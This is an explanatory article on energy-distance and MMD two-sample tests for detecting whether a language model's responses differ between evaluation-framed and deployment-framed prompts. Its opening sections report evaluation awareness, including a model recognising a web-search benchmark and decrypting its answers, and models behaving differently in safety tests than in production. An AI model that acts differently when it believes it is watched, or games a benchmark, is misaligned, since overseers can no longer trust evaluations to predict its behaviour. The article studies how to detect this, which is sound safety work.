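# Energy-distance and kernel two-sample tests for comparing a language model's responses under evaluation and deployment prompts

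## What the test is asked to decide

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same probability distribution. The most familiar ones compare averages. Energy-distance and kernel tests compare whole distributions, and they need only a measure of how far apart or how alike any two observations are, so they can be used on text, including a language model's responses. An evaluator could use them to check whether a model responds the same way to prompts that look like a safety test as to prompts that look like ordinary use.

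Nobody appears to have published an energy-distance or kernel two-sample test comparing a model's responses under evaluation and deployment prompts. But researchers have run these tests on the responses of models that companies serve online, and others have measured how behaviour shifts when a prompt hints that the model is being evaluated.

### Why behaviour under test may not carry over

A safety evaluation gives a model prompts and grades how it handles them. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the evaluation should measure the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether one of its models is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. These decisions all concern how the model will later respond to other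 people's prompts, but the score only measures how it responded to the evaluator's.

Evaluations rest on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) spells out. The assumption fails if a model infers from cues in the prompt that it is being evaluated and responds differently as a result. Anthropic's tests are open to this problem. In its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, one model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions of simulated scenarios, and another model scored the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists among the audit's blind spots that the scenarios do not come from the distribution of real deployments and that flaws in the simulated computer systems can alert the model that it is being tested.

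Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not its behaviour changes. The model may state this in its output or written reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

The latest figures on evaluation awareness are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026. Mythos and Fable are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card as reporting that 43% of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a ten-point scale. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

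The model may have recognized the test in more than 43% of transcripts, because the scale measures more than recognition. A score between 2 and 5 covers both weak evidence of awareness and awareness that has no connection to anything the model does. A 6 requires readouts of the model's internal state that connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema finds the card's wording confusing enough to call the true prevalence unclear, and the scores are themselves a judge model's interpretation of another model's activations.

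Counting only the times a model mentions a test would give a much lower estimate of how often it recognises one. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They extracted a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of short prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" on one side and "an AI evaluator" on the other. At each model's best layer, position along that direction correctly ordered a random message from a real user and a random benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Users' messages and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so part of the 70% may have little to do with recognising a test. Yet when each model gave 3,000 responses to questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of them contained no written sign of awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report*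 (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

None of these rates measures how much behaviour changes. Sometimes a model clearly acts on recognising a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of hard web searches while working on it and decrypted the answers. By contrast, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into English and found transcripts in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 internally treated the situation as a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. In other transcripts, it never mentioned the test and behaved well.

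One of the transcripts in which the model behaved well shows the difficulty. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make the user's major life decisions and kept pointing the user to a therapist and to people in their life. Nothing in the conversation referred to grading, but the readouts included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The transcript cannot settle whether the model would have been as careful with a real person, because that depends on how it would have responded in the same conversation without whatever revealed the test, and no such transcript exists.

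cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes that it is in a test, and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of it for Mythos 5.2, in direction or in size. Even the direction is hard to guess. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, whereas peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, cut that model's rate of illicit shortcuts from 34% to 7% by adding one line about a benchmark.

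### The question, stated exactly

A language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software that runs it draws one response according to those probabilities. The probabilities form the response distribution, written P(y | x) for response y and prompt x. "Prompt" here means everything in the model's input, including the developer's instructions, earlier turns, files and tool results. Settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, count as part of the model.

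If an evaluator ran an exact copy of a real user's full prompt with the same weights and settings, the response distribution would be the same as the user's, because only the prompt can carry information to the model about whether it is being evaluated or deployed. So if the model behaves differently in deployment, deployment prompts must differ from evaluation prompts in some feature that affects the responses.

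The condition about weights and settings is easy to break by accident. The public version of Mythos 5.1, called Fable 5.1, has classifiers that send some requests to older models. Anthropic reports that roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. An evaluator who compared the bare model in the laboratory with the product in use would find a difference even if evaluation awareness played no part.

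Much of the difference between prompts is of no interest for this purpose. People in deployment ask for other things than evaluators do, and a model ought to answer different requests differently. It helps to split the prompt in two. The task, t, is the underlying request, apart from any wording that suggests a test or real use. The frame, f, is the part that makes the prompt look like an evaluation, like a deployment interaction, or like neither. The question is then whether

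P(y | t, evaluation frame) = P(y | t, deployment frame)

for every response y and every task t in the set.

The equation is only worth testing if the frame should not affect the responses, which evaluators have to decide beforehand because no statistic can establish it. For example, a line that names a benchmark has no bearing on how much paracetamol an adult can safely take, but a model should consider a line saying that a database is a disposable copy when deciding whether to delete it. Evaluators are looking for dependence on features of the frame that they consider irrelevant to the task.

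A weaker version of the question is whether responses pooled across tasks have the same distribution in both frames. Suppose the evaluation frame raises the refusal rate on one task from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 80% to 20%. An evaluator who pools the tasks and records only refusals sees a 50% rate in both frames and concludes that the frame had no effect. Such cancellation is less likely with full texts, because they usually show which task they answer, but evaluators want to know whether the task-by-task equation holds.

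### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks, one of which is to state the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The evaluator writes two prompts for each task, with the request worded identically in both. The evaluation prompt opens with a line that places the conversation in a safety benchmark, and the deployment prompt opens with a line of similar length that introduces an ordinary user of a chat application. The evaluator then draws 50 responses to each of the 40 prompts, using the same model weights and settings throughout, which gives 1,000 responses in the evaluation frame and 1,000 in the deployment frame. Every task supplies one twentieth of each sample, so the prompt mix, meaning the share of each kind of task, is the same in both.

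The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis, which here is that the frame makes no difference to the response distribution of any of the 20 tasks. Even if this hypothesis is true, the samples from the two frames will differ by chance. If the model refuses the painkiller question with probability 0.3 in both frames, 50 responses from each will contain 15 refusals on average, but chance could easily produce 12 in one frame and 18 in the other.

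A test therefore needs a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the two samples diverge, and a way to judge whether its value is larger than chance would readily produce. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the frame has no effect on the responses, and it does not measure how large the effect is.

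Evaluators usually report a difference when the p-value is at or below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05. A valid test keeps the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a difference when the null hypothesis is true, at or below that threshold. An evaluator who ran a valid test with a threshold of 0.05 on 100 models, none of which reacted to the frame, should expect up to about five false alarms.

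A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose the evaluation frame raises the refusal rate on every task from 30% to 40%. A standard comparison of two proportions at the 0.05 threshold would detect this change about 18% of the time using only the painkiller task, with 50 responses per frame, and more than 99% of the time using all 20 tasks, with 1,000 responses per frame. A p-value above the threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test's power.

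### What a single score can miss

Even if refusals are what matters, comparing only their proportions can hide important differences between responses. Developers do summarise safety with such proportions. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. This figure combines refusals with pivots and doesn't show what happened in the other 11.1%, which could be anything from a vague paragraph to complete instructions.

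Now suppose that in the running example the model refuses 300 times out of 1,000 in each frame. In the evaluation frame, the other 700 answers give the relevant warnings, but in the deployment frame most of the other 700 omit them. Comparing refusal counts would miss this difference because the counts are identical. Such a failure is plausible, since Anthropic found a pattern in the activations of Mythos 5.1 in which the model treated a caveat as important and then omitted it from the response.

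If two response distributions are equal, any score computed from the responses has the same distribution in both, and so the same mean. Equality on one score does not imply equality on the others. Even on a single score, two models can have the same mean but very different distributions. Few people would want to deploy a model on questions about medicine doses if its answers rated 0 out of 10 half the time and 10 the other half, yet its mean is the same as that of a model whose answers all rate 5.

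If the evaluation frame merely makes the model greet the user more formally, the null hypothesis is false, and with enough data a whole-distribution test that is sensitive to wording will reject it. A small p-value also doesn't show which behaviour changed, or whether the change was for the worse. An evaluator who already knows what to look for, as peralice did with shortcuts, will usually do better to count it, because the count is easier to interpret and a test based on it will often have more power against that particular change. The whole-distribution test is most useful for changes that nobody thought to score. Even then, what it can detect depends on how the evaluator measures the distance between two responses. If leaving out a warning barely changes that distance, the test is unlikely to detect the omission.

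## The energy distance and why it equals a maximum mean discrepancy

The energy distance is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. Take the painkiller question from the running example. Let P be the model's response distribution under the evaluation prompt and Q its response distribution under the deployment prompt. From here on, X and Y both stand for responses: X and X′ are two independent responses from P, and Y and Y′ are two independent responses from Q. The energy distance is

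D(P, Q) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E means the average over random draws and |X − Y| is the distance between two responses. Assume for now that an embedding has turned each response into a list of numbers, and that the distance is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between those lists.

E|X − Y| is the average distance between an evaluation response and a deployment response. It can be large even when the frame has no effect, because a model that varies its wording can give very different responses to the same prompt. The terms E|X − X′| and E|Y − Y′| measure this variation within each frame, and the formula subtracts them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are equal and D is zero. If responses are 0.6 apart on average within each frame and 0.7 apart between frames, D is 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.2.

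Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, trace the idea to lectures that Székely gave in the mid-1980s. The name comes from Newton's gravitational potential energy. They treat observations as heavenly bodies whose statistical potential energy is zero only if the null hypothesis is true. They published the two-sample test in 2004, and Baringhaus and Franz (2004) published it independently in *On a new multivariate two-sample test*. Baringhaus and Franz subtract half the within-sample distances from the between-sample distances. With averages in place of their sums, this gives D/2.

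### When it is finite and when it is zero

D is well defined if the average distances are finite, which they are when X and Y have finite means. Some distributions with very heavy tails fail this condition, but embeddings scaled to length 1 always meet it because no two of them are more than 2 apart.

With Euclidean distance, D is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. Neither fact is obvious from the formula. The usual proof goes through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of P at a frequency u is c_P(u) = E exp(iu·X), the average position after each X has been turned into a point on the unit circle at angle u·X. Two distributions with the same characteristic function at every u are identical. Székely and Rizzo show that, for embeddings with r numbers in them,

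D(P, Q) = (1/C) ∫ |c_P(u) − c_Q(u)|² / |u|^(r+1) du

where C is a positive constant that depends only on r. The integrand is a square divided by a positive number, so the integral cannot be negative, and it can only vanish if the characteristic functions agree. The weight 1/|u|^(r+1) is largest at low frequencies, which correspond to broad differences such as a shift in the mean. Fine-grained differences count for less, but they all count. The weight is also special: under some technical conditions, no other weight gives a result that stays the same when the data are rotated and grows in proportion when they are stretched.

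These guarantees can fail for other distances. Suppose an evaluator records only whether a response states the dose and whether it gives a warning, and uses the city-block distance, which here is the number of features on which two responses differ. In the evaluation frame, half the responses have both features and half have neither. In the deployment frame, half state the dose without a warning and half warn without stating the dose. Any evaluation response differs from any deployment response on exactly one feature, so E|X − Y| = 1. Two responses from the same frame differ on no features half the time and on two features the other half, so their average distance is also 1. D is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though no evaluation response has the same features as any deployment response.

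D can even be negative. Suppose P is uniform over two responses and Q is uniform over three others. Every response from P is at distance 1 from every response from Q, and different responses from the same distribution are at distance 2. This distance is a metric, since no route through a third point is shorter than the direct distance. The average distance is 1 between the distributions, 1 within P and 4/3 within Q, so D = −1/3.

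Negative type is the condition that rules this out. A distance d has negative type if, for any finite list of points x₁, x₂, … and any weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to zero,

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0.

If we weight each point of P by its probability and each point of Q by minus its probability, the weights add up to zero and the double sum is −D. Strong negative type is the stricter condition that D is positive whenever P and Q differ and have finite average distances.

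The city-block distance has negative type but not strong negative type. According to *Same But Different* (2019), all the L^p distances with p from 1 (city-block) to 2 (Euclidean) have negative type. Euclidean distance has strong negative type, as does the distance in any separable Hilbert space, a generalisation of Euclidean space that allows infinitely many dimensions. If a distance has only negative type, an evaluator can raise it to any power between 0 and 1 to get strong negative type, as Lyons (2011) shows in *Distance covariance in metric spaces*. In the dose-and-warning example, taking the square root leaves the between-frame distances at 1 but shrinks the distance of 2 to about 1.41, so D rises from 0 to about 0.59.

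### Kernels, mean embeddings and MMD

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar test by way of similarities. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores the similarity of two items and acts as an inner product of their features:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

Here φ(x) is a list of features of x, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The list may be infinitely long, but the calculations use only k. A symmetric function k is a kernel exactly when it is positive definite, meaning that Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at least zero for any points xᵢ and weights wᵢ.

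The mean embedding of P is the average feature list, μ_P = Eφ(X). The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the length of the difference between two mean embeddings. Its square expands like any squared difference:

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩
= E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

The last line follows because the inner product of two averages is the average inner product of independent draws.

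The MMD is called a "maximum" because it also equals the largest value of E s(X) − E s(Y) over all scores s in a class that the kernel determines. An evaluator who compares refusal rates has chosen one score in advance, whereas the MMD uses whichever score in the class separates the frames most.

Which differences the MMD can detect depends on the kernel. If k(x, y) is the inner product of two embeddings, the mean embedding is the ordinary mean, and the MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) describes the mean embedding as lossless under mild conditions, which the widely used Gaussian kernel meets.

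### The equivalence, line by line

The formulas for D and MMD² contain the same three averages with the signs reversed, as expected if distance is the opposite of similarity. But for several years nobody had shown that the energy distance is an MMD. Researchers who worked on the two methods discussed the link in 2009, for the closely related tests of independence, but did not resolve it. The obstacle was that the weight on the characteristic functions has an infinite total, while the standard theorem about kernels that depend only on x − y requires a finite one.

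Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, got around this with a kernel that also depends on where x and y lie relative to a fixed reference point z:

k(x, y) = ½[d(x, z) + d(y, z) − d(x, y)]

This function is positive definite exactly when d has negative type. Geometrically, it is the inner product of two vectors in feature space, one from z to x and one from z to y.

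Now put this kernel into the formula for MMD². Write a for E d(X, z) and b for E d(Y, z). Since X′ has the same distribution as X, E d(X′, z) is also a, and likewise for Y′ and b. Then

E k(X, X′) = a − ½E d(X, X′)
E k(Y, Y′) = b − ½E d(Y, Y′)
2E k(X, Y) = a + b − E d(X, Y)

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives

MMD² = a + b − ½E d(X, X′) − ½E d(Y, Y′) − a − b + E d(X, Y)
= E d(X, Y) − ½E d(X, X′) − ½E d(Y, Y′)
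= ½D(P, Q)

Energy distance is therefore twice MMD squared. The reference point z cancels, so an evaluator can choose any z. Changing z shifts every feature list by the same amount, so both mean embeddings shift equally and the difference between them stays the same. The equality also implies that, for distributions with finite average distances, the distance kernel is characteristic exactly when d has strong negative type. In the dose-and-warning example, the kernel therefore gives two different distributions the same mean embedding.

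The route also runs in reverse. Start from any kernel that gives different items different features, and define

d(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

This is the squared distance between the features of x and y, and it has negative type. In 2E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′), the terms E k(X, X) and E k(Y, Y) cancel, leaving 2MMD² again. So every such kernel test is an energy test with some distance, if we allow distances that violate the triangle inequality. The distance from a Gaussian kernel violates it, although its square root does not.

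### Four points by hand

Suppose each response is a single number, and the samples are {0, 1} from one frame and {2, 3} from the other. The four distances between the samples are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. If each point may pair with itself, the four ordered pairs within {0, 1} have distances 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average within {2, 3} is also 0.5. The energy statistic is 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.

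With the reference point z = 0, the kernel of two nonnegative numbers x and y is the smaller of the two. Within {0, 1} the kernel values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25. Within {2, 3} they are 2, 2, 2 and 3, with an average of 2.25. Between the samples they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 2.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, half the energy statistic. Moving the reference point to 3 changes the within-sample averages but not MMD².

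| Calculation | Average within {0, 1} | Average within {2, 3} | Average between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with self-pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | D = 3 |
| Kernel, z = 0, with self-pairs | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | MMD² = 1.5 |
| Kernel, z = 3, with self-pairs | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | MMD² = 1.5 |
| Distance, without self-pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 | D = 2 |
| Kernel, z = 0, without self-pairs | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | MMD² = 1 |

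In this case, the feature list of a number x is the stretch of the line from 0 to x, and the kernel measures how much two stretches overlap. The mean embedding of a sample gives, at each position on the line, the share of the sample that lies beyond it. The two samples' shares differ by 0.5 between 0 and 1, by 1 between 1 and 2, and by 0.5 between 2 and 3. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, as before.

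### Biased and unbiased estimates

The energy statistic of 3 includes each point's zero distance to itself, which lowers the within-sample averages. If we exclude these zeros because they aren't distances between independent responses, the average within each sample is 1 and the statistic is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

The version with the zeros is biased upward. With n independent responses from P and m from Q, it exceeds the true energy distance by E|X − X′|/n + E|Y − Y′|/m on average. With 50 responses to the painkiller question in each frame and an average distance of 0.6 between responses, the average excess is 0.024 even if the frame has no effect. The version without the zeros is unbiased, meaning it averages to the true value over many repetitions.

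If P and Q are equal, the true value is zero, so an unbiased estimate must sometimes be negative to balance the times it is positive. There are three ways to split the four points into two pairs. Comparing {0, 1} with {2, 3} gives 2, while comparing {0, 2} with {1, 3} or {0, 3} with {1, 2} gives −1, because the points are farther apart on average within those pairs than between them. The three estimates average zero. If we include the zero distances from each point to itself, the estimates become 3, 1 and 1, which average about 1.67.

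The unbiased estimate can be negative even when the distance satisfies the negative-type condition. Székely and Rizzo prefer the biased version because it is never negative, which makes it easier to interpret as a distance. Stone (2026) leaves out the self-pairs in *PTED*, a software package for the energy test. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) uses the biased form of MMD² to train a model, because it typically gives steadier gradients in small samples, and the unbiased form to evaluate the result. When the two samples are the same size, both versions rank the possible splits of the data in the same order, so a test that shuffles the labels gives the same result with either. The choice matters more when someone reports the estimate as a measure of how large the difference is.

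Some papers drop the half, so anyone comparing these numbers across papers also has to check the convention. In *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels*, Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012) first write the distance kernel without the half and then scale it by ½. Stone uses −|x − y| as the kernel, with no half and no reference point, which makes MMD² equal to the energy distance. In *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) get the same equality by putting the half into the distance. Stone also calls D the squared energy distance, because only its square root is a metric. For the four points with self-pairs, "the energy distance" could therefore mean 3 or about 1.73, and "MMD squared" could mean 1.5 or 3.

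### Distance kernels and Gaussian kernels

The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth. The corresponding distance is 2[1 − exp(−|x − y|²/2h²)], which levels off at 2 as x and y move apart. If h is very small, almost every pair of different responses is close to 2 apart, so the statistic barely distinguishes a near paraphrase from an unrelated answer. If h is very large, the distance is nearly proportional to |x − y|², so the statistic depends almost entirely on the means. h is commonly set to the median distance between points in the combined samples. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* instead averages seven Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from 0.5 to 50, to avoid relying on one value.

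The distance kernel has no bandwidth to tune. Multiplying every number in the embeddings by ten also multiplies the energy distance by ten, and does not change how the actual split compares with any other. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, the same rescaling could change the result.

The energy distance does have an exponent, though, because |x − y| can be replaced by |x − y|^q. For 0 < q < 2, it is still zero only for equal distributions, provided the averages are finite. At q = 2, it becomes twice the squared difference between the means. For example, the samples {0, 3} and {1, 2} have the same mean, so the statistic with self-pairs included is 0 at q = 2, but it is 1 at q = 1.

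Sejdinovic and colleagues compared these choices on artificial data. When two normal distributions differed only in the mean of one coordinate, the ordinary energy test (q = 1) and a Gaussian kernel with median bandwidth performed about equally well. When they differed only in the variance of one coordinate, the Gaussian kernel did much better, but its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. On a normal distribution with a fine ripple added, the two tests again performed very similarly, but lowering q to 1/3 made the energy test almost error-free even for very fine ripples. The exponent therefore acts much like a bandwidth, with small values suited to fine detail. Sejdinovic and colleagues call q = 1 a reasonable heuristic, though it did not give the most powerful test in their independence experiments.

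In more recent comparisons, the choice made less difference. Stone ran the energy test and the median-bandwidth Gaussian test on samples of 100 numbers with a shifted mean or a larger spread, and on samples of 2,048 images of handwritten digits with added noise, missing zeros or blended digits. The two tests gave nearly identical results in all of these cases. They differed only on an artificial model that had almost memorised its training data, because Stone's energy test also flags suspiciously low values of its statistic, which MMD tests usually don't.

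For an evaluator with no particular change in mind, q = 1 is a sensible default. The evaluator still has to choose a distance. Stretching one coordinate of the embedding gives differences along that coordinate more weight, which can make D larger or smaller relative to chance for the same two sets of responses.

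## Measuring the distance between two responses

The energy test can only detect changes that alter the distances between responses, so the choice of distance determines how easily it detects a change such as a missing warning. A poor distance reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms, as long as the evaluator computes the distance from the responses alone. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing a prompt shifts the cosine similarities between responses. They warn that a non-significant result does not imply that the model's text has the same distribution before and after the change.

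The table shows what the energy distance compares for a single task under six ways of measuring the distance between two responses. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Distance between two responses | D is above zero exactly when the frames differ in |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance between embeddings of length 1 | the mean embedding |
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | the distribution of embeddings |
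| Hamming distance: the number of positions with different tokens | how often some token appears at some position |
| Exact match: 0 if the texts are identical, otherwise 1 | the probability of some exact text |
| Judge's category: 0 if it is the same, otherwise 1 | the share of some category |
| Agent's tool choice: 0 if it is the same, otherwise 1 | the share of some choice |

### Why cosine distance compares only means

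Many embedding models scale their output to length 1, and people usually compare such embeddings by cosine similarity, which is then just the inner product x·y. Cosine distance is 1 − x·y. Let μ_P and μ_Q be the average embeddings of the responses in the two frames. Because the average inner product of independent draws is the inner product of their averages,

D = 2(1 − μ_P·μ_Q) − (1 − μ_P·μ_P) − (1 − μ_Q·μ_Q)
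= μ_P·μ_P + μ_Q·μ_Q − 2μ_P·μ_Q
= |μ_P − μ_Q|²

For embeddings of length 1, |x − y|² = 2(1 − x·y), so using the cosine distance 1 − x·y is the same as using the exponent q = 2, up to a constant factor. The energy distance is then zero whenever the two mean embeddings are equal.

In a two-dimensional example, each response's embedding is a point on a circle of radius 1. In the evaluation frame, half the responses lie 60 degrees to one side of a chosen direction and half lie 60 degrees to the other. In the deployment frame, three quarters lie exactly in that direction and one quarter lie in the opposite direction. Both frames have the same mean, halfway from the centre to the circle, so D under cosine distance is 0, even though an evaluator would want to know about the quarter in the opposite direction. D under Euclidean distance is 0.75.

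Cosine distance picks up a general increase in variety, because the mean of unit-length embeddings gets shorter as they spread out. It misses changes in how responses spread around the mean when the mean stays the same. To fix this, an evaluator who already has a table of cosine distances only needs to take the square root of every entry, because the Euclidean distance between these embeddings is the square root of twice the cosine distance.

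In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar use an energy distance between embedded responses to measure how much a model's output depends on each word of a prompt. They leave the choice of pairwise score open but illustrate the method with cosine similarity, which makes the statistic compare only the means. This limitation does not apply to their other test, because it compares the whole distribution of similarity scores within and between the samples.

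### What moves an embedding

The choice of embedding model probably matters more than the choice of distance formula. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranked text generators using four measures of distance between distributions, including energy distance and MMD², and five embedding models. For a fixed embedding model, the four rankings were nearly identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Switching the embedding model substantially changed the rank of several generators.

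Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, and wording often affects the distance between two texts more. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model write two variants of each of 8,327 short texts: a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite that kept the facts but was usually several times longer. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine similarities were 0.99 for the near-copy and 0.83 for the rewrite, which correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.13 and 0.59. Even after Adeola trained the embedding model to place the faithful rewrite closer, it did so only 29% of the time.

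Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a deployed product meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The product flagged none of 56 such changes. "Withhold the study drug" and its rewrite, "administer the study drug", had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

Frias also shows that such results make embeddings look worse than they are. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words, so a naive comparison confuses meaning with word overlap. When Frias matched the word overlap across the two kinds of pairs, the two best of nine embedding set-ups gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The set-up in the deployed product performed close to chance. These comparisons used only ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that evaluators should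 choose their embedding model carefully.

A two-sample test is also better at detecting small, consistent differences than a product that judges one pair of texts against a threshold. If the deployment prompt removes the same warning from hundreds of answers, their embeddings shift in a similar direction, and together these small shifts can provide strong evidence. Random rewording has no consistent direction, but it adds noise that makes the shift harder to detect. A change of tone that affects most of the words will therefore usually be much easier to detect than a missing warning, even though the warning matters more.

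Embedding distance is less sensitive to a change in one sentence when the response is long, because many embedding models average over the text. If a response's embedding were the average of ten sentence embeddings, replacing one sentence would move it by only a tenth of the distance between the old sentence's embedding and the new one's. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain averaging also pulls the result further from the individual sentences the more those sentences differ from one another. Real embedding models do more than average, but this relationship largely held when the researchers embedded ten-sentence texts whole, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

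Where a difference appears in a response may also affect the measured distance. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that embedding-based search models favour documents that are short, match the query literally or have the relevant material near the start. The paper studied search rather than comparisons of responses, but it gives some reason to worry that embeddings could underweight a warning at the end of a response.

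One alternative is to keep an embedding for every token and measure the distance between two responses as the MMD between their sets of token embeddings. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 32 models, and the resulting distances between models had a correlation of 0.98 with those from one embedding per response. That result compares whole models, so token embeddings might still help when responses differ by a single missing sentence. The paper uses squared MMD, which would bring back the problem with cosine distance if an evaluator used it directly in the energy formula, but taking the square root avoids this.

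An evaluator can check a distance before relying on it by randomly splitting 100 responses from one frame into two halves, deleting the warnings from one half and running the test. If the test usually misses the deletion, it is unlikely to find missing warnings in a real comparison of that size.

### Matching tokens by position

Hamming distance needs no embedding model. Fill up the shorter responses with a special filler token until every response has L positions, and let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which x and y have the same token. The Hamming distance is then L − k(x, y). Substituting it into the energy distance gives

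D = 2[L − E k(X, Y)] − [L − E k(X, X′)] − [L − E k(Y, Y′)]
= E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)
= MMD²

The factor of two from the earlier equivalence is missing because the Hamming distance is half the distance that corresponds to this kernel, which is k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y) = 2L − 2k(x, y).

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this kernel to check whether companies that serve open-weight models really serve the published weights. The best-known kernel test of model endpoints is therefore an energy test. The test counts matches only between responses to the same prompt. No prompt appears in both the evaluation and deployment frames, so an evaluator who compares them has to count matches between responses to the same task instead.

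Gao, Liang and Guestrin show that this kernel's mean embedding is a list of how often each token appears at each position. The test therefore misses a change in which tokens occur together if these frequencies stay the same. The earlier example of answers that state a dose, give a warning, or do both used a Hamming distance with two positions, and D was zero because each feature was equally common in both frames. As in that example, taking the square root of the distance restores sensitivity to combinations, at least in principle.

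A bigger practical problem is aligning the words of the two responses. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation but, compared word by word, don't match at any of the five positions. A single extra word at the start of a response can also cause mismatches at every later position.

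The Hamming test is therefore very sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared five models' responses without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to their responses when the system prompt was a single space. The Hamming test showed a difference for three of the five models. Across three harmless system prompts, it showed a difference in 10 of 15 comparisons, while an MMD test on embeddings did so in 3.

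Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because they wanted to know whether the model had changed. An evaluator who compares frames wants to know whether the prompt changes the responses, and some of these alarms may be correct for that question. They are still not useful, because evaluation and deployment prompts differ by far more than a space, and a Hamming test could therefore reject for almost any pair of frames, including two deployment frames.

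Other string comparisons have different weaknesses. Exact match can in theory detect any difference between distributions, but if all 100 responses to the painkiller question are different texts, every distance is 1 and the statistic is the same however the evaluator splits them. It suits multiple-choice letters and other very short answers. Counting all shared substrings also detects any difference in theory, but is slow to compute. Gao, Liang and Guestrin also tried exp(−edit distance), where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It handles insertions better than Hamming but was much weaker overall, perhaps because it drops below 0.001 after seven edits and so behaves almost like exact match.

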